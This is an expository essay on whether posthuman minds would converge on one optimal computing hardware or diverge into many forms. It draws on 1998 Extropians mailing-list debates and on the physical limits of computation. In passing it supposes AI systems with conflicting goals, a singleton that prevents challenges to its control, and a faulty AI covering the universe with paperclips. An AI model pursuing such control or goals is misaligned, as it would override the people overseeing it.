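# Whether advanced intelligences would converge on one way of computing or diverge into many forms

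## What counts as a substrate, a form and convergence

In discussions of the far future, convergence is the idea that posthumans would end up alike, however different they were at the start. Posthumans are descendants or creations of humanity whose abilities far exceed those of any person now living. One argument for convergence is that physics permits some best way of computing, that every sufficiently clever mind would find it, and that all of them would therefore move onto the same hardware. This hardware is usually called computronium, meaning matter arranged to compute as well as physics allows. The opposing argument is that posthumans would branch into many forms, just as competition among the descendants of a common ancestor on Earth produced bacteria, oaks and people. Subscribers to the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum for people interested in future technology, argued both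 positions in 1998.

The answer affects how many kinds of mind there will ever be, which matters to anyone who values variety or fears that a single kind might turn out to be bad. It also affects whether those minds compete, since identical machines can fight over the same matter and energy, while unlike ones may use different resources and leave each other alone. Finally, it affects how much anyone can predict today. If all advanced minds run on hardware close to the physical limits, some facts about them follow from physics alone. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone From the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, reason this way when they suggest that large computing structures around stars might be visible as cool sources of far-infrared light, a scenario they call entirely hypothetical. If history and competition shape the minds instead, they are probably much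 harder to predict, as today's animals would have been three billion years ago.

### Hardware, architecture and minds

A bit is the information in a choice between two alternatives, such as 0 and 1, and any object with two distinguishable states can hold one. A logical operation turns bits into other bits by a fixed rule. AND, for instance, gives 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. A computer combines many such operations, and very little in that description depends on what the parts are made of. Scharf and Witkowski's examples include the carbon chemistry of living cells, silicon chips (which presumably cannot work above about 1,410°C, where silicon melts), a mechanical computer of tungsten that could run at up to 3,422°C, and convection cells in a fluid, which an engineer could in principle use to perform logic. They also point out that the standard mathematical models of computation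 have proved equivalent, so one general-purpose computer can do what another can, given enough memory and time. If one kind of hardware is best, it must therefore be best in speed, capacity, energy use or robustness, and hardware that ranks first on one of these may not rank first on another.

An ordinary computer has three levels. The lowest is the physical substrate, which is the material and basic design of the parts, such as the silicon transistors in a laptop. Above it is the architecture, the set of operations available to programmers. Programs run on top. One kind of processor chip runs millions of different programs, from chess engines to weather models, and inspecting the bare chip would not reveal which. In the posthuman case, the top level holds minds or lineages of minds. A form is a distinct kind of mind, machine or lineage, whatever substrate it runs on.

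Engineers separated the lower two levels on purpose. In *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, Amdahl, Blaauw and Brooks (1964) used "architecture" for "the attributes of a system as seen by the programmer", as distinct from the logical design and the physical implementation. According to the paper, the computers of the 1950s had no such division between the programmer's machine and the engineer's. The System/360 architecture covered six models that differed in performance by a factor of 50. The smallest moved data 8 bits at a time and the largest 64. Five of the six took their control sequences from a read-only store, while the largest used conventional circuits. Yet a valid program that ran on one model would run on any other that had the storage, attachments and optional features it needed, as long as its logic did not implicitly depend on timing. According to *Case study: IBM's System/360-370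 Architecture*, the design remained usable through two major revisions of the product line and 23 years of technological change.

Philosophers dispute whether the same kind of mental state can occur in different physical systems, a possibility they call multiple realizability. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, traces the argument to Hilary Putnam, who held in 1967 that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be hungry or in pain although their brains are unlikely to share the same states. Memory may be another example, since it depends on the hippocampus in humans and on quite different structures, called mushroom bodies, in bees. Sceptics have re-examined the details of such cases. In a well-known experiment, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing. The animals could still see, but much worse than ordinary ferrets,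 and their auditory tissue had developed some of the distinctive anatomy of visual tissue, apparently because it was now doing the same job.

Ordinary software shows that one substrate can run many different programs, but how far a mind resembles a program remains an open question. If minds are like programs, one substrate can carry an enormous range of them. But if a mind's character depends closely on its physical make-up, as sceptics argue, a shared substrate would also narrow the range of forms.

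### The four possible outcomes

Counting substrates and forms separately gives four outcomes. The cases below are imaginary.

- One substrate, one form. Machines convert the matter around every reachable star into the same computing material, and on all of it run copies of a single mind with the same aims and habits of thought.
- One substrate, many forms. The material is the same everywhere, but it carries millions of lineages as unlike as a chess engine and a payroll program. They trade for machine time, or steal it.
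- Many substrates, one form. A single mind runs on silicon close to a star, on superconducting circuits in the cold far from it, and on engineered living tissue on a planet between them. A visitor who put the same question to each would get the same answer, some sooner than others.
- Many substrates, many forms. Biological humans persist on a few planets, machines of several incompatible kinds occupy the rest, and each lineage keeps to the places where its own hardware works well.

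The extremes were already familiar on the mailing list in 1997, when Anders Sandberg replied to a correspondent who had contrasted a future in which "we all become one" with "a cambrian explosion of new kinds of beings", an allusion to the burst of new animal groups in the fossil record some 540 million years ago. Sandberg preferred the explosion. These extremes leave out the mixed cases, in which the two lines of reasoning can both be correct. The argument that physics allows one best computer concerns the substrate, while the argument that competition breeds variety mainly concerns the forms. Someone who accepts both should expect the second outcome on the list, with many different minds running on uniform hardware.

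### Alike in what respect, and for what reason

Convergence occurs when systems with different starting points become alike in a stated respect. Divergence occurs when systems become less alike in a stated respect, whether or not they share an origin. The respect has to be stated because two civilizations could come to use the same switching element while wanting different things. Copies of one program are alike but have not converged, because they started out the same.

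Members of a single civilization can end up with uniform hardware, even if it is mediocre, by copying each other's designs, buying from the same factory, following the same standard or conquering whoever differs. If two civilizations that never met arrived at the same design, the cause would have to be something common to both, and the obvious candidates are physics and logic. A match between them would therefore be much stronger evidence for a single best design than any amount of agreement within one civilization. This evidence is hypothetical for now, because nobody has a second civilization to examine.

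Dan Clemmensen proposed a match of this kind, though in motives rather than hardware, in a 1996 thread on the Extropians list headed *Darwinian Extropy*. He suggested that there might be only one superintelligence (a mind far beyond the human) in each star system, and that all of them might separately have concluded that star travel is uneconomical. Someone replied that he needed a plausible process to produce so much agreement, and that without one pushing towards conformity "one should expect diversity". Clemmensen claimed only that his picture was plausible. The demand for a process seems right, and it is easier to meet for hardware than for motives. A wasteful computer uses extra energy whatever its owner wants, whereas an unusual aim isn't automatically a disadvantage unless competitors are around to exploit it.

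A design can also become universal because it came early. The System/360 designers set out to give customers a dependable base for a decade of planning and programming, and each program customers write for such a base makes it harder to leave. The architecture may therefore have lasted because it was excellent, or because it was adequate and had become too expensive to abandon. This dependence on early events is called path dependence, and it can keep a worse option in place. To tell whether designs converged on the best one or merely an early one, an observer needs to compare the outcome with an independent history that began differently, or with a better rival that failed to displace the incumbent.

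### Counting kinds

Ecologists and economists have more precise terms than "one form" and "many forms". Stirling (2007), in *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, divides diversity into variety (the number of types), balance (how evenly things are spread across them) and disparity (how different the types are from each other). Other things being equal, an increase in any one of these raises diversity. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* makes the same claim.

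The number of types can mislead badly when used alone. Leinster (2020), in *Entropy and Diversity*, notes that there are eight species of great ape, but that 99.99% of all great apes are human, so that in effect the planet has one species. A family of measures called Hill numbers makes "in effect" precise. If type *i* holds a share *p*ᵢ of the whole, the effective number of types is

$$D_q = \left(\sum_i p_i^{\,q}\right)^{1/(1-q)}$$

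where *q* sets how much weight common types get relative to rare ones. At *q* = 0 the formula simply counts the types. At *q* = 1, where the exponent is undefined, one takes the limit, whose logarithm is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. At *q* = 2 the common types dominate the result.

Suppose ten kinds of posthuman mind share the available computing power. If each has a tenth, the effective number is 10 at every value of *q*. If one kind has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the effective number is still 10 at *q* = 0, but it falls to about 1.6 at *q* = 1 and 1.2 at *q* = 2. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) gives a similar contrast between two forests, with values of 10 and about 1.2 at *q* = 2. Leinster holds that no value of *q* is right or wrong, since scientists choose different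 ones for different purposes. Low values are more useful to someone who wants rare kinds of mind to survive somewhere, and high values to someone who wants to know which kinds will run things. The shares also need a unit, because counting individuals and measuring computing power could give very different answers if one mind were the size of a planet.

Disparity is harder to measure. Stirling observes that twenty varieties of beetle make a less diverse community than a smaller number of species drawn from insects, reptiles and mammals. Leinster describes measures that include the similarity between types. In the version for *q* = 2, if two kinds of mind each make up half the population and are rated 90% similar, the effective number of kinds is about 1.05. That result depends on how similarity is judged. Stirling doubts that any single index could combine the three properties in a uniquely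 robust way, and he stresses that judgements of difference depend on perspective and come before any count, since they decide what counts as a separate type. This is a serious difficulty for posthumans, because an observer who compares circuits could count one kind in the same population where an observer who compares aims counts a million, and both could be correct.

### Replicators, fitness and selection

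The case for divergence borrows its vocabulary from evolutionary biology. A replicator is anything that brings about copies of itself. Richard Dawkins, who introduced the term, defined it more broadly, as anything "of which copies are made", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001). That includes a sheet of paper in a photocopier. The narrower sense is close to what he called an active replicator, one with some influence on its own chances of being copied, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* explains. Dawkins identified longevity, fecundity and copying fidelity, the probability that a given unit of information is copied without error, as the basic properties of replicators.

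Darwin's example of wolves illustrates the remaining terms. Wolves vary in leg length, and this variation is heritable because longer-legged wolves tend to have longer-legged offspring. Long legs help a wolf catch prey, so long-legged wolves tend to leave more offspring, which means they have higher fitness in those surroundings. Selection is the resulting change in the population, as heritable variants that leave more copies become more common.

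Natural selection does not require organisms or DNA. The biologist George Williams defined an evolutionary gene in 1966 as hereditary information on which selection acts several or many times faster than the information changes by itself. A self-copying program or the design of a mind could meet this definition. Critics of Dawkins have argued that offspring need only resemble their parents, so a mind that designs a successor partly modeled on itself may also fall within the theory. If copying were perfect and nobody deliberately altered a design, no new variants would appear, and selection could only sort the existing ones.

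Selection can reduce or preserve variety as well as increase it. In Darwin's example of the wolves, it removes the short-legged variant and leaves the population more uniform. In other populations, each of two variants does better when it is rare, so selection maintains a stable mix of both. Darwin used his theory to explain plant species that keep two forms of flower. So even proof that posthumans undergo selection would not settle whether they end up as one form or many.

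## How the two arguments were first stated

In November 1998, subscribers to the Extropians list spent several days arguing over whether separate individuals would exist after the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than people begin to change the world faster than people can follow. *The Extropian Creed* (Goertzel, 2000) describes the Extropians as futurists centred in California who wanted every kind of technology to advance as fast as possible. The participants largely assumed that posthumans would exist. The three most relevant here are Anders Sandberg, who wrote from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm; Eugene (later Eugen) Leitl, who wrote from a university address in Munich; and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was working on plans for an artificial intelligence (AI) that would improve its own design.

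### Five billion copies of walking

On 19 November Yudkowsky (1998) guessed that posthumans who maximized efficiency would not duplicate calculations. He asked whether the human race needed five billion copies of the procedure for walking, and concluded that ideal efficiency would require a single entity "among all the races of all the Universes". But he allowed that moral concerns might override efficiency, or that the speed of light might prevent distant parts from working as one.

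Sandberg replied the next day that efficiency has to include robustness. An accident can destroy an ability that exists in only one copy, and a mind spread over great distances may need a skill that it left in the outer solar system. He also asked what the efficiency was for, since nobody had named a goal. Yudkowsky had no answer to that, but he thought five copies would protect an ability as well as five billion. Several different procedures for the same task might be safer still, because identical copies can all fail in the same way. Sandberg took this as a reason to have individuals. Yudkowsky disagreed, because someone reduced to one specialized procedure would hardly be a person.

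They also disagreed about old designs. Yudkowsky expected posthumans to use a "vast excess of computing power" to redesign old programs from scratch. Sandberg (1998) wondered where the excess would come from, when the same computing power could store descendants or run useful programs. Yudkowsky assumed that computing power would keep growing, and predicted that any old code in a central position would be rewritten. He had already noted that nobody should use more computing power to improve a procedure than the unimproved procedure would use. By that rule, the things most worth perfecting are those in constant use, which include the hardware because every program runs on it. New hardware can also run old programs, as IBM's System/360 did. Old designs are therefore probably a weaker obstacle to uniform hardware than to uniform software.

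Sandberg made his case for variety in two sentences of his message of 21 November. He saw a built-in bias towards whatever is good at surviving, because survivors pass on their information. If survival came to depend on software and patterns, he expected strategies "at least as diverse as the current memes". Memes are ideas, tunes, habits and other pieces of culture that spread by imitation. In July 1997 Sandberg had already imagined diversity growing exponentially because memes multiply, mutate and are selected faster than before.

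This is an analogy with human culture, and Sandberg didn't explain what would keep so many strategies coexisting. He came closest when he remarked that the best way of programming probably depends on the problem, which would favour different strategies wherever posthumans face different problems. His prediction also covers only software and ways of surviving, not hardware.

### The optimum and the ecology

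Yudkowsky doubted that there would be a collection of individuals. He thought goals converge at high enough intelligence, "just like pictures of the truth". He also doubted that evolution was compatible with a singleton, a single top-level decision-making agency that can prevent challenges to its control. Every civilization that passed through a Singularity might behave identically from the outside, for instance by expanding in all directions at the speed of light or by diving into a black hole, which would leave no differences in success for selection to act on.

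Leitl combined the two positions. He supposed that posthumans would very early discover a provably optimal "omega" hardware, probably an array of quantum dots (specks of semiconductor small enough to confine single electrons), and convert all the matter they could reach into it. He expected this uniform hardware to support a virtual ecology, ranging from primitive self-copying patterns to godlike intelligences, with variety coming from both deliberate design and Darwinian evolution. He thought signal delays would keep individuals compact. A message from one light-minute away takes sixty billion ticks of a nanosecond clock to arrive, and a mind that waited for it would seem motionless to its neighbours.

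A day earlier, Leitl (1998) had described a trade-off that such programs would face. Memory that holds skills from the past is unavailable for computing new solutions. A program that stores too much loses to rivals that store less, while one that stores nothing has to keep reinventing its skills. He called both extremes absurd but didn't say whether the best compromise would be the same for every program. If it were, even this trade-off would make the programs more alike.

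Leitl drew the idea of uniform hardware from a passage by Norman Margolus, a physicist of computation. He had given the passage on 17 November in answer to someone who asked where the word "computronium" came from. Margolus expected the most powerful general-purpose computers of the distant future to be large crystalline arrays of identical elements, because identical elements are easier to control, design, build and test. This argument from engineering convenience would favour uniformity within one builder's machines even if several kinds of element performed equally well, but two builders could each follow it and choose different elements.

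Yudkowsky accepted that an optimum existed but distrusted Leitl's guess about what it was. He wrote that people would have named a different technology before the 1990s and would name yet another in ten years. A few decades earlier, they would have imagined star-sized collections of miniature vacuum tubes. He argued that one can infer that an optimum exists without knowing what it is, because there is sometimes "such a flagrant local and global optimum that all processes converge there". He reasoned that the two best ways of obtaining computation, if they exclude each other, are unlikely to yield results of the same order of magnitude, so every civilization would choose the better one.

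Leitl had also warned that a civilization of clones would be unstable, because one deviant part could spread through the rest. Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of the worst attacker that errors can produce grows only as the logarithm of the available computing power, so the defences don't need to grow any faster. This is right for a purely random search, which takes about 2ⁿ attempts to find a particular string of *n* bits, so 10³⁰ attempts will find a string of about 100 bits. But evolution can keep a partial success and build on it, so it can reach much longer strings with the same number of attempts. Yudkowsky also limited his claim to a world without deliberate attacks, and he didn't believe such attacks would happen.

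### The argument for many forms, in premises

Nobody on the list wrote out the case for divergence as a formal argument, but Leitl came close in September 2000, when he summarized the premises of Darwinian evolution as "imperfect replication in face of limited resources". With the remaining steps filled in, the argument is as follows.

1. Advanced systems make copies of themselves.
2. The copying is imperfect, so copies vary and pass on some of their differences.
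3. Resources are limited, so not every copy can go on multiplying.
4. Selection therefore acts on the variants.
5. Selection yields many forms.
6. Advanced systems will therefore take many forms.

Leitl added that the imperfection and the shortage both arguably follow from replication, given the constraints of the physical world. The shortage is easy to check. If a one-kilogram machine and its descendants double in number each generation, they outweigh the Earth after 83 generations. Expanding into space only postpones the shortage, because even at the speed of light, the volume colonists can reach grows with the cube of time, which is eventually slower than exponential growth. A population could limit its own numbers, but each member would need a reason to obey the limit, and any that ignored it would spread.

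The claim about imperfection is weaker. Heat, radiation and wear can disturb any physical process, so the chance of an error is presumably never exactly zero. But error correction can reduce it, and if the copies stop existing before the first uncorrected error occurs, the premise is true but has no effect. Selection can also act on an error only if the error is heritable and changes the number of copies.

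The opening premise can also be disputed. A mind that grows by adding memory to itself has not made a copy, so a single mind of any size could exist without belonging to a population. Leitl had a reason to expect a population. In September 1999 he predicted that AI written by human programmers would never become relevant, and that the easier route was artificial life, in which programs copy themselves and evolve inside a computer. Minds that arose this way would already be replicators. Copying with random errors is an additional assumption for minds that someone designed or that design their own successors.

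Selection can also leave a population uniform, as it does with Darwin's wolves. Leitl allowed for this in July 1998, in a message about how far the complexity of self-copying machines would diverge. He wrote that divergence was "not certain", because the smallest possible replicator might be the Darwinian equivalent of a single deep global minimum. If the possible designs form a landscape in which lower ground means greater success, a population at the lowest point stays there because every nearby design is worse, and nothing much more complex can evolve. Futurists call the resulting swarm of tiny, all-consuming machines grey goo. Leitl thought that individuals the size of stars or larger were also possible, and wanted artificial-life experiments on the question.

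Some evidence of this kind had already appeared on the list. In *Delicate complexity?* (1998), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, discussed Hal Finney's report of an artificial-life project in which trivial strategies kept taking over, so the programmers had to add ad hoc rules to get richer behaviour. Bostrom pointed out that people find simple outcomes boring and adjust the simulation until something interesting happens, and he wondered whether the same taste leads them to overestimate how complex the far future will be. A second-hand report of one toy world is weak evidence about posthumans, but it is a reason to ask for a separate defence of step 5.

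The argument lacks a condition, roughly that no single form does best in every place and against every mix of rivals. Leitl probably had such a condition in mind when he appealed to coevolution. In February 1998 he had explained that a major part of what determines a creature's fitness is "the other guys", who are evolving as well. Biologists call this a Red Queen race, after the Lewis Carroll character who has to run to stay in the same place. But in such a race each new champion can eliminate the last, so that the population keeps changing but contains only one form at a time. Variety also requires that rare forms have an advantage or that different forms live on different resources. The argument still lacked such a condition in 2004, when a participant in a mailing-list dispute answered the claim that selection uses up variation by pointing to the "billions of species" on Earth.

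### The argument for one design, in premises

The argument for convergence is also spread across several messages. Yudkowsky's examples of an optimum were courses of action, such as expanding at the speed of light, but his reasoning applies equally to hardware.

1. One design yields far more computation from the same matter and energy than any rival.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent system finds that design.
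3. Existing designs do not prevent its adoption.
4. Differing goals do not prevent its adoption.
5. All sufficiently intelligent systems therefore adopt it.

The word "far" matters in the opening premise. Yudkowsky expected a clear winner because he thought a near tie between the best options was improbable. This is plausible for options as different as a shell of machinery around a star and a black hole, but less plausible for similar circuit designs, which might differ by a few per cent. He gave no evidence for either case.

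How much better a new design is also determines how easily it displaces an existing one. Suppose that rebuilding a computer takes a time *T*, during which it does no work, and that the new design is *r* times as fast. The rebuilt computer then makes up the lost work in a time *T*/(*r* − 1). If rebuilding takes a century, a design 100 times as fast makes up the loss in about a year, while one that is 1% faster needs 10,000 years. An owner with no enemies might still think that worthwhile. An owner with rivals nearby would take a serious risk by ceasing to think for a hundred years, so competition can preserve an inferior design as well as remove it.

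In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky (1998) took a bolder view of old designs. He wrote that human programmers alter existing code because they lack the patience to start again, whereas a superintelligence doesn't get bored and would have no reason to alter what it could reconstruct. This answers the objection that rebuilding is tedious, but Sandberg's objection was about the resources it would require.

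Yudkowsky's scepticism about quantum dots raises doubt about whether every civilization would find the best design. If the apparent best technology changes every ten years, the true optimum may lie far beyond anything now known, and civilizations could settle on different approximations to it. Leitl expected them to reach the physical limits very quickly. The premise that they would all find the best design is safer if he was right, or if the last improvements before the optimum are small enough to ignore.

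### Where the arguments collide

The two arguments are compatible in Leitl's picture, where many forms of program run on one kind of hardware. The programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for hardware, and each new block of circuitry gives them more of it without adding to the variety of its design. Bostrom (1998) similarly distinguished unified control from having a single mind. His singleton might have one mind or contain many independent ones, and it could even adopt the goal of letting humans and posthumans pursue their own ends without coercion.

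Both arguments apply to hardware if the machines themselves reproduce. Leitl briefly mentioned this possibility, describing hosts and parasites of all sizes evolving in physical space. Even then, the arguments need not conflict. If one design yields far more computation than any other, and computation helps a machine to multiply, selection will favour that design and spread it among machines that would never have worked it out. The arguments conflict only if different designs do best under different conditions, such as heat and cold, or if the design that copies itself fastest is not the one that computes fastest. In either case, the first premise of the convergence argument is false, at least for the machines that survive.

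The disagreement about minds was real, and Bostrom thought it reflected two styles of thinking. Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson, as he understood them, expected checks and balances, trade-offs and diminishing returns to let many strategies coexist. Yudkowsky, and to some extent Bostrom himself, thought posthuman society might be brittle and collapse into a simple state. Diminishing returns would help variety because a strategy that gains less from each additional unit of resources leaves room for others. If returns increase with size instead, the leader can extend its lead until nobody else remains.

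Hanson replied that this did not capture his opinion well. He was unsure how much complexity there would be in the long term, but he expected some to persist because the world is already complex, he foresaw no transition sudden enough to wipe that complexity away, and the large amount of existing capital gives everyone a reason to remain compatible with varied older versions. Yudkowsky thought that posthuman society would be either maximally complex or maximally simple. He argued that people evolved to notice contests between closely matched forces, and so they imagine the universe as more balanced than it is. If that is right, it undermines the intuition that checks and balances will persist. But it gives no reason to expect the simple extreme rather than the complex one, and Yudkowsky did not claim that it did.

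### Goals and objective morality

Yudkowsky was confident that minds as well as machines would converge because of his view of ethics. The first assumption he listed as separating him from Leitl was that morality is objective, so goals after the Singularity would converge to the objective values. He concluded that there would be "no competition". He listed Leitl's opposing assumption as the view that entities with conflicting goals would try to destroy or consume each other.

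*Singularity Analysis* gives Yudkowsky's reasoning. He argued that questions of morality are questions of truth, and that truths are more stable than lies in a mind that keeps revising itself. In his view, an arbitrary goal, such as a taste for chocolate, has no deep justification, so it must survive every change of architecture and every new doubt, and if it fades out once it doesn't come back. He put the chance at 85% that there is some level of intelligence above which justified goals are certain to win, at least for AIs that humans could design. Even without such a level, he thought they were nearly certain to win. He rated two exceptions "very slightly plausible": that there is more than one ultimate good, and that superintelligences keep arbitrary goals, perhaps including some that humans programmed into them.

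The argument assumes that a mind drops whatever it cannot justify. But a mind that evaluates proposed changes by its present goals has a reason to keep those goals, because a successor without them would do less to achieve them. On 4 December Bostrom raised a different objection, rejecting Yudkowsky's assumption that nobody yet knows what the objective morality is. He argued that everybody on the list knew it is wrong to torture innocent people for a small amount of fun. Three days later he said both that a superintelligence could work out what people mean by "good" and that its makers should build particular values into it. If the makers still have to supply the values, greater intelligence guarantees that a mind knows what is good, but not that it wants what is good.

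Yudkowsky gave up the view over several years. According to *That Tiny Note of Discord*, an essay about his younger self, his first doubt came in 2000, when he realized that some people might prefer an AI not to kill them even if life were meaningless. This led him to ask how one would specify a fallback morality for a machine. According to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, in 2001 he still treated such work as a contingency plan for the unlikely event that his original view was wrong, and even in 2002 he wasn't sure his earlier plan would have failed. By May 2004 he had changed his position, and in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) he treated friendliness in an AI as an objective for its designers to describe. In the later essay *Morality as Fixed Computation*, he assumed that an AI with a faulty design might cover the universe with paperclips.

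Three premises of the convergence argument do not depend on objective morality: that one design is much the best, that every capable system would find it, and that older machines would not block it. These are claims about physics, search and resources. Without objective morality, the premise about goals still holds in a narrower form, because minds with very different aims may all prefer a computer that does more with the same energy. A paperclip maker could use the best available hardware for planning and still turn most of its matter into paperclips, so a shared design would not mean that everything becomes computronium.

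The predictions of a single form and no competition lose their support, as does Yudkowsky's confidence about internal defence. His logarithmic argument assumed that nobody would attack on purpose, but minds with conflicting goals may have reasons to. This leaves him much closer to Leitl's picture of rivals on uniform hardware than he was in 1998. He could still reject the rivalry if a singleton were strong enough to suppress it, but the singleton would have to use force or agreement, whereas he had once expected intelligence alone to prevent rivalry.

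## Whether physics allows one best computer

The argument for convergence assumes that one design yields far more computation than any other from the same matter and energy. Physics sets limits on energy, speed, memory and the delay between distant parts for any computer, but these limits favour a single design only if one machine can approach all of them together.

### The limits

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out what it costs to erase a bit, which means setting it to 0 whatever it was before. The laws of motion never merge two different starting states into one, so some trace of the old value has to survive somewhere. If it survives in the random motion of nearby molecules, the machine has given off heat. The least possible amount per bit is

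$$E_{\text{erase}} = kT\ln 2$$

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the absolute temperature of whatever receives the heat. At 300 K, about room temperature, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Refrigerating the computer doesn't get round the limit, because pumping the heat back up to the temperature of the surroundings takes at least as much energy as the colder erasure saved. Real erasers may always do somewhat worse. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review, cites work by Paul Riechers and Mile Gu, who argued in 2021 that for almost every quantum state erasure cannot reach the bound.

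Energy also limits speed. Norman Margolus, whose crystalline arrays had inspired Leitl, proved with Lev Levitin in the 1990s that a quantum system with average energy *E* above its lowest possible energy needs at least π*ħ*/2*E* seconds to change into a clearly distinguishable state. Here *ħ* is the reduced Planck constant, 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. A computer can therefore perform at most

$$\frac{2E}{\pi\hbar} \approx 6\times10^{33}\,E$$

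operations per second, with *E* in joules. As Lloyd (2000), in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, pointed out, this total doesn't depend on the architecture. If a thousand gates share the energy that one gate had, each runs a thousandth as fast. According to *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025), quantum computers reach the limit, provided one counts only the energy of the interactions that operate their gates, and the capture of light in photosynthesis can reach it too. A laboratory machine and a leaf have little else in common, so a computer can evidently reach this limit without having any particular design.

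The limit on memory comes from the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. A sphere of radius *R* metres that contains *E* joules can hold at most

$$I = \frac{2\pi R E}{\hbar c \ln 2}$$

bits, where *c* is the speed of light. For matter this comes to 2.6 × 10⁴³ bits per kilogram of mass and metre of radius. Sandberg (1999), in *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, calculated that a proton could hold 44 bits and a hydrogen atom about four million. The atom does so much better because it is far larger, although it weighs almost the same.

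Finally, no signal travels faster than light, which is why Leitl expected individuals to stay compact. The faster they think, the more compact they need to be. Light travels just over an inch in one step of a 10-gigahertz computer, according to a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Computation Between the Stars* (2018). Sandberg estimated that a human-like mind running at normal human speed could extend over 30,000 kilometres before delays began to slow it. At a million times that speed, the same mind would have to fit within 30 metres.

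### A kilogram at the limit

Lloyd applied these limits to a one-kilogram, one-litre "ultimate laptop". If it could compute with all its mass-energy, about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, it would perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. He estimated its memory at 2.1 × 10³¹ bits by treating the contents as hot radiation and counting the distinguishable states. Bekenstein's limit for the same mass and size is nearly 10¹¹ times higher.

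The memory would be a plasma at about 600 million degrees, which Lloyd compared to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in ten billion went wrong, correcting the errors would require about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, roughly the entire output of the Sun. He concluded that such a computer would have to run well below the maximum speed. He also described a cooler version, in which each atomic nucleus in a kilogram of ordinary matter stores a bit and natural electromagnetic interactions do the logic. It would hold about 10²⁵ bits and perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. Its memory would be two million times smaller than the ultimate laptop's and its speed fifty billion times lower, and Lloyd thought the limits on memory would be easier to approach.

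Compressing the laptop lets signals cross it sooner but reduces the number of available states. At the extreme, it becomes a black hole 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius, which would hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, exactly Bekenstein's limit for that mass and radius, and would still perform 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. In the litre-sized machine, a bit can flip about ten billion times while a signal crosses from one side to the other, whereas in the black hole a signal gets round in about the time one bit takes to flip. The litre-sized machine is therefore better for work that needs a lot of memory or splits into many independent parts, and the black hole is better for a long chain of steps in which each depends on the last.

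The two cases are easy to mix up. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), a review, gives 10¹⁷ bits as the most that a one-kilogram ultimate laptop could store. That is Lloyd's figure for the black hole, rounded up, and his one-litre computer could store 200 trillion times as much.

The true limits may also be lower. According to *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, gravity restricts the accuracy of clocks, which lowers the maximum for a one-kilogram computer to about 10⁴⁷ operations per second if it is highly parallel and 10⁴² if it is purely serial. If so, many slow gates outperform one fast gate, and physics favours parallel computers more than Lloyd thought.

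### One square metre of radiator

For machines less extreme than Lloyd's, getting rid of heat is a large part of the problem. Suppose a computer in space stores 10⁹ joules, about the energy in 30 litres of petrol, and has one square metre of radiator facing a dark sky. Suppose also that it reaches Landauer's limit, spends all its energy on erasing bits and is at the same temperature as its radiator.

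An ideal radiator sheds *σT*⁴ watts per square metre, where *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Dividing this by the energy per erasure gives the number of erasures per second:

$$\frac{\sigma T^4}{kT\ln 2} = \frac{\sigma T^3}{k\ln 2}$$

The energy cost falls in proportion to temperature, but the rate falls as its cube.

| | At 300 K | At 30 K |
|---|---|---|
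| Energy per erasure | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J | 2.9 × 10⁻²² J |
| Heat shed | 459 W | 0.046 W |
| Erasures per second | 1.6 × 10²³ | 1.6 × 10²⁰ |
| Time until the store is empty | 25 days | 690 years |
| Total erasures | 3.5 × 10²⁹ | 3.5 × 10³⁰ |

The cold computer does ten times as much computation with its energy, at a thousandth of the speed. It needs 69 years to overtake the total that the hot one reached in 25 days, so an owner who has to finish within a lifetime might well prefer the hot one. Every deadline has a best temperature, at which the energy store runs out exactly at the deadline. A hotter machine would waste energy, and a colder one would leave some unused. With these figures, the best temperature is 154 K for a deadline of one year and 49 K for a century.

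An owner with plenty of material could instead use a thousand square metres of radiator at 30 K to match the hot computer's speed with a tenth of the power. But a large radiator uses matter that could have held memory, and it pushes the computing elements further apart. The choice therefore depends on whether energy, time or matter is scarcest.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. AND loses information because an output of 0 can come from three different pairs of inputs, but NOT doesn't, because its input can be worked out from its output. In 1973 Charles Bennett, also of IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any computation using only operations that lose no information, an approach called reversible computing.

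AND can be made reversible by keeping its inputs. A gate named after the engineer Tommaso Toffoli takes three bits and flips the third only if the other two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the others, which don't change. Applying the gate again restores the original three bits. A long calculation of this kind fills the memory with intermediate results, so the computer copies the answer into blank memory and then runs the calculation backwards, which turns the intermediate results back into blanks. This takes extra steps and some extra memory.

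Some erasure is still needed to prepare blank memory and to correct errors, because correction turns many possible faulty states into a single right one. Sandberg added that a computer cannot always undo what it learns from outside, since the outside world changes unpredictably. A civilization that ignored its surroundings could avoid this last kind of erasure.

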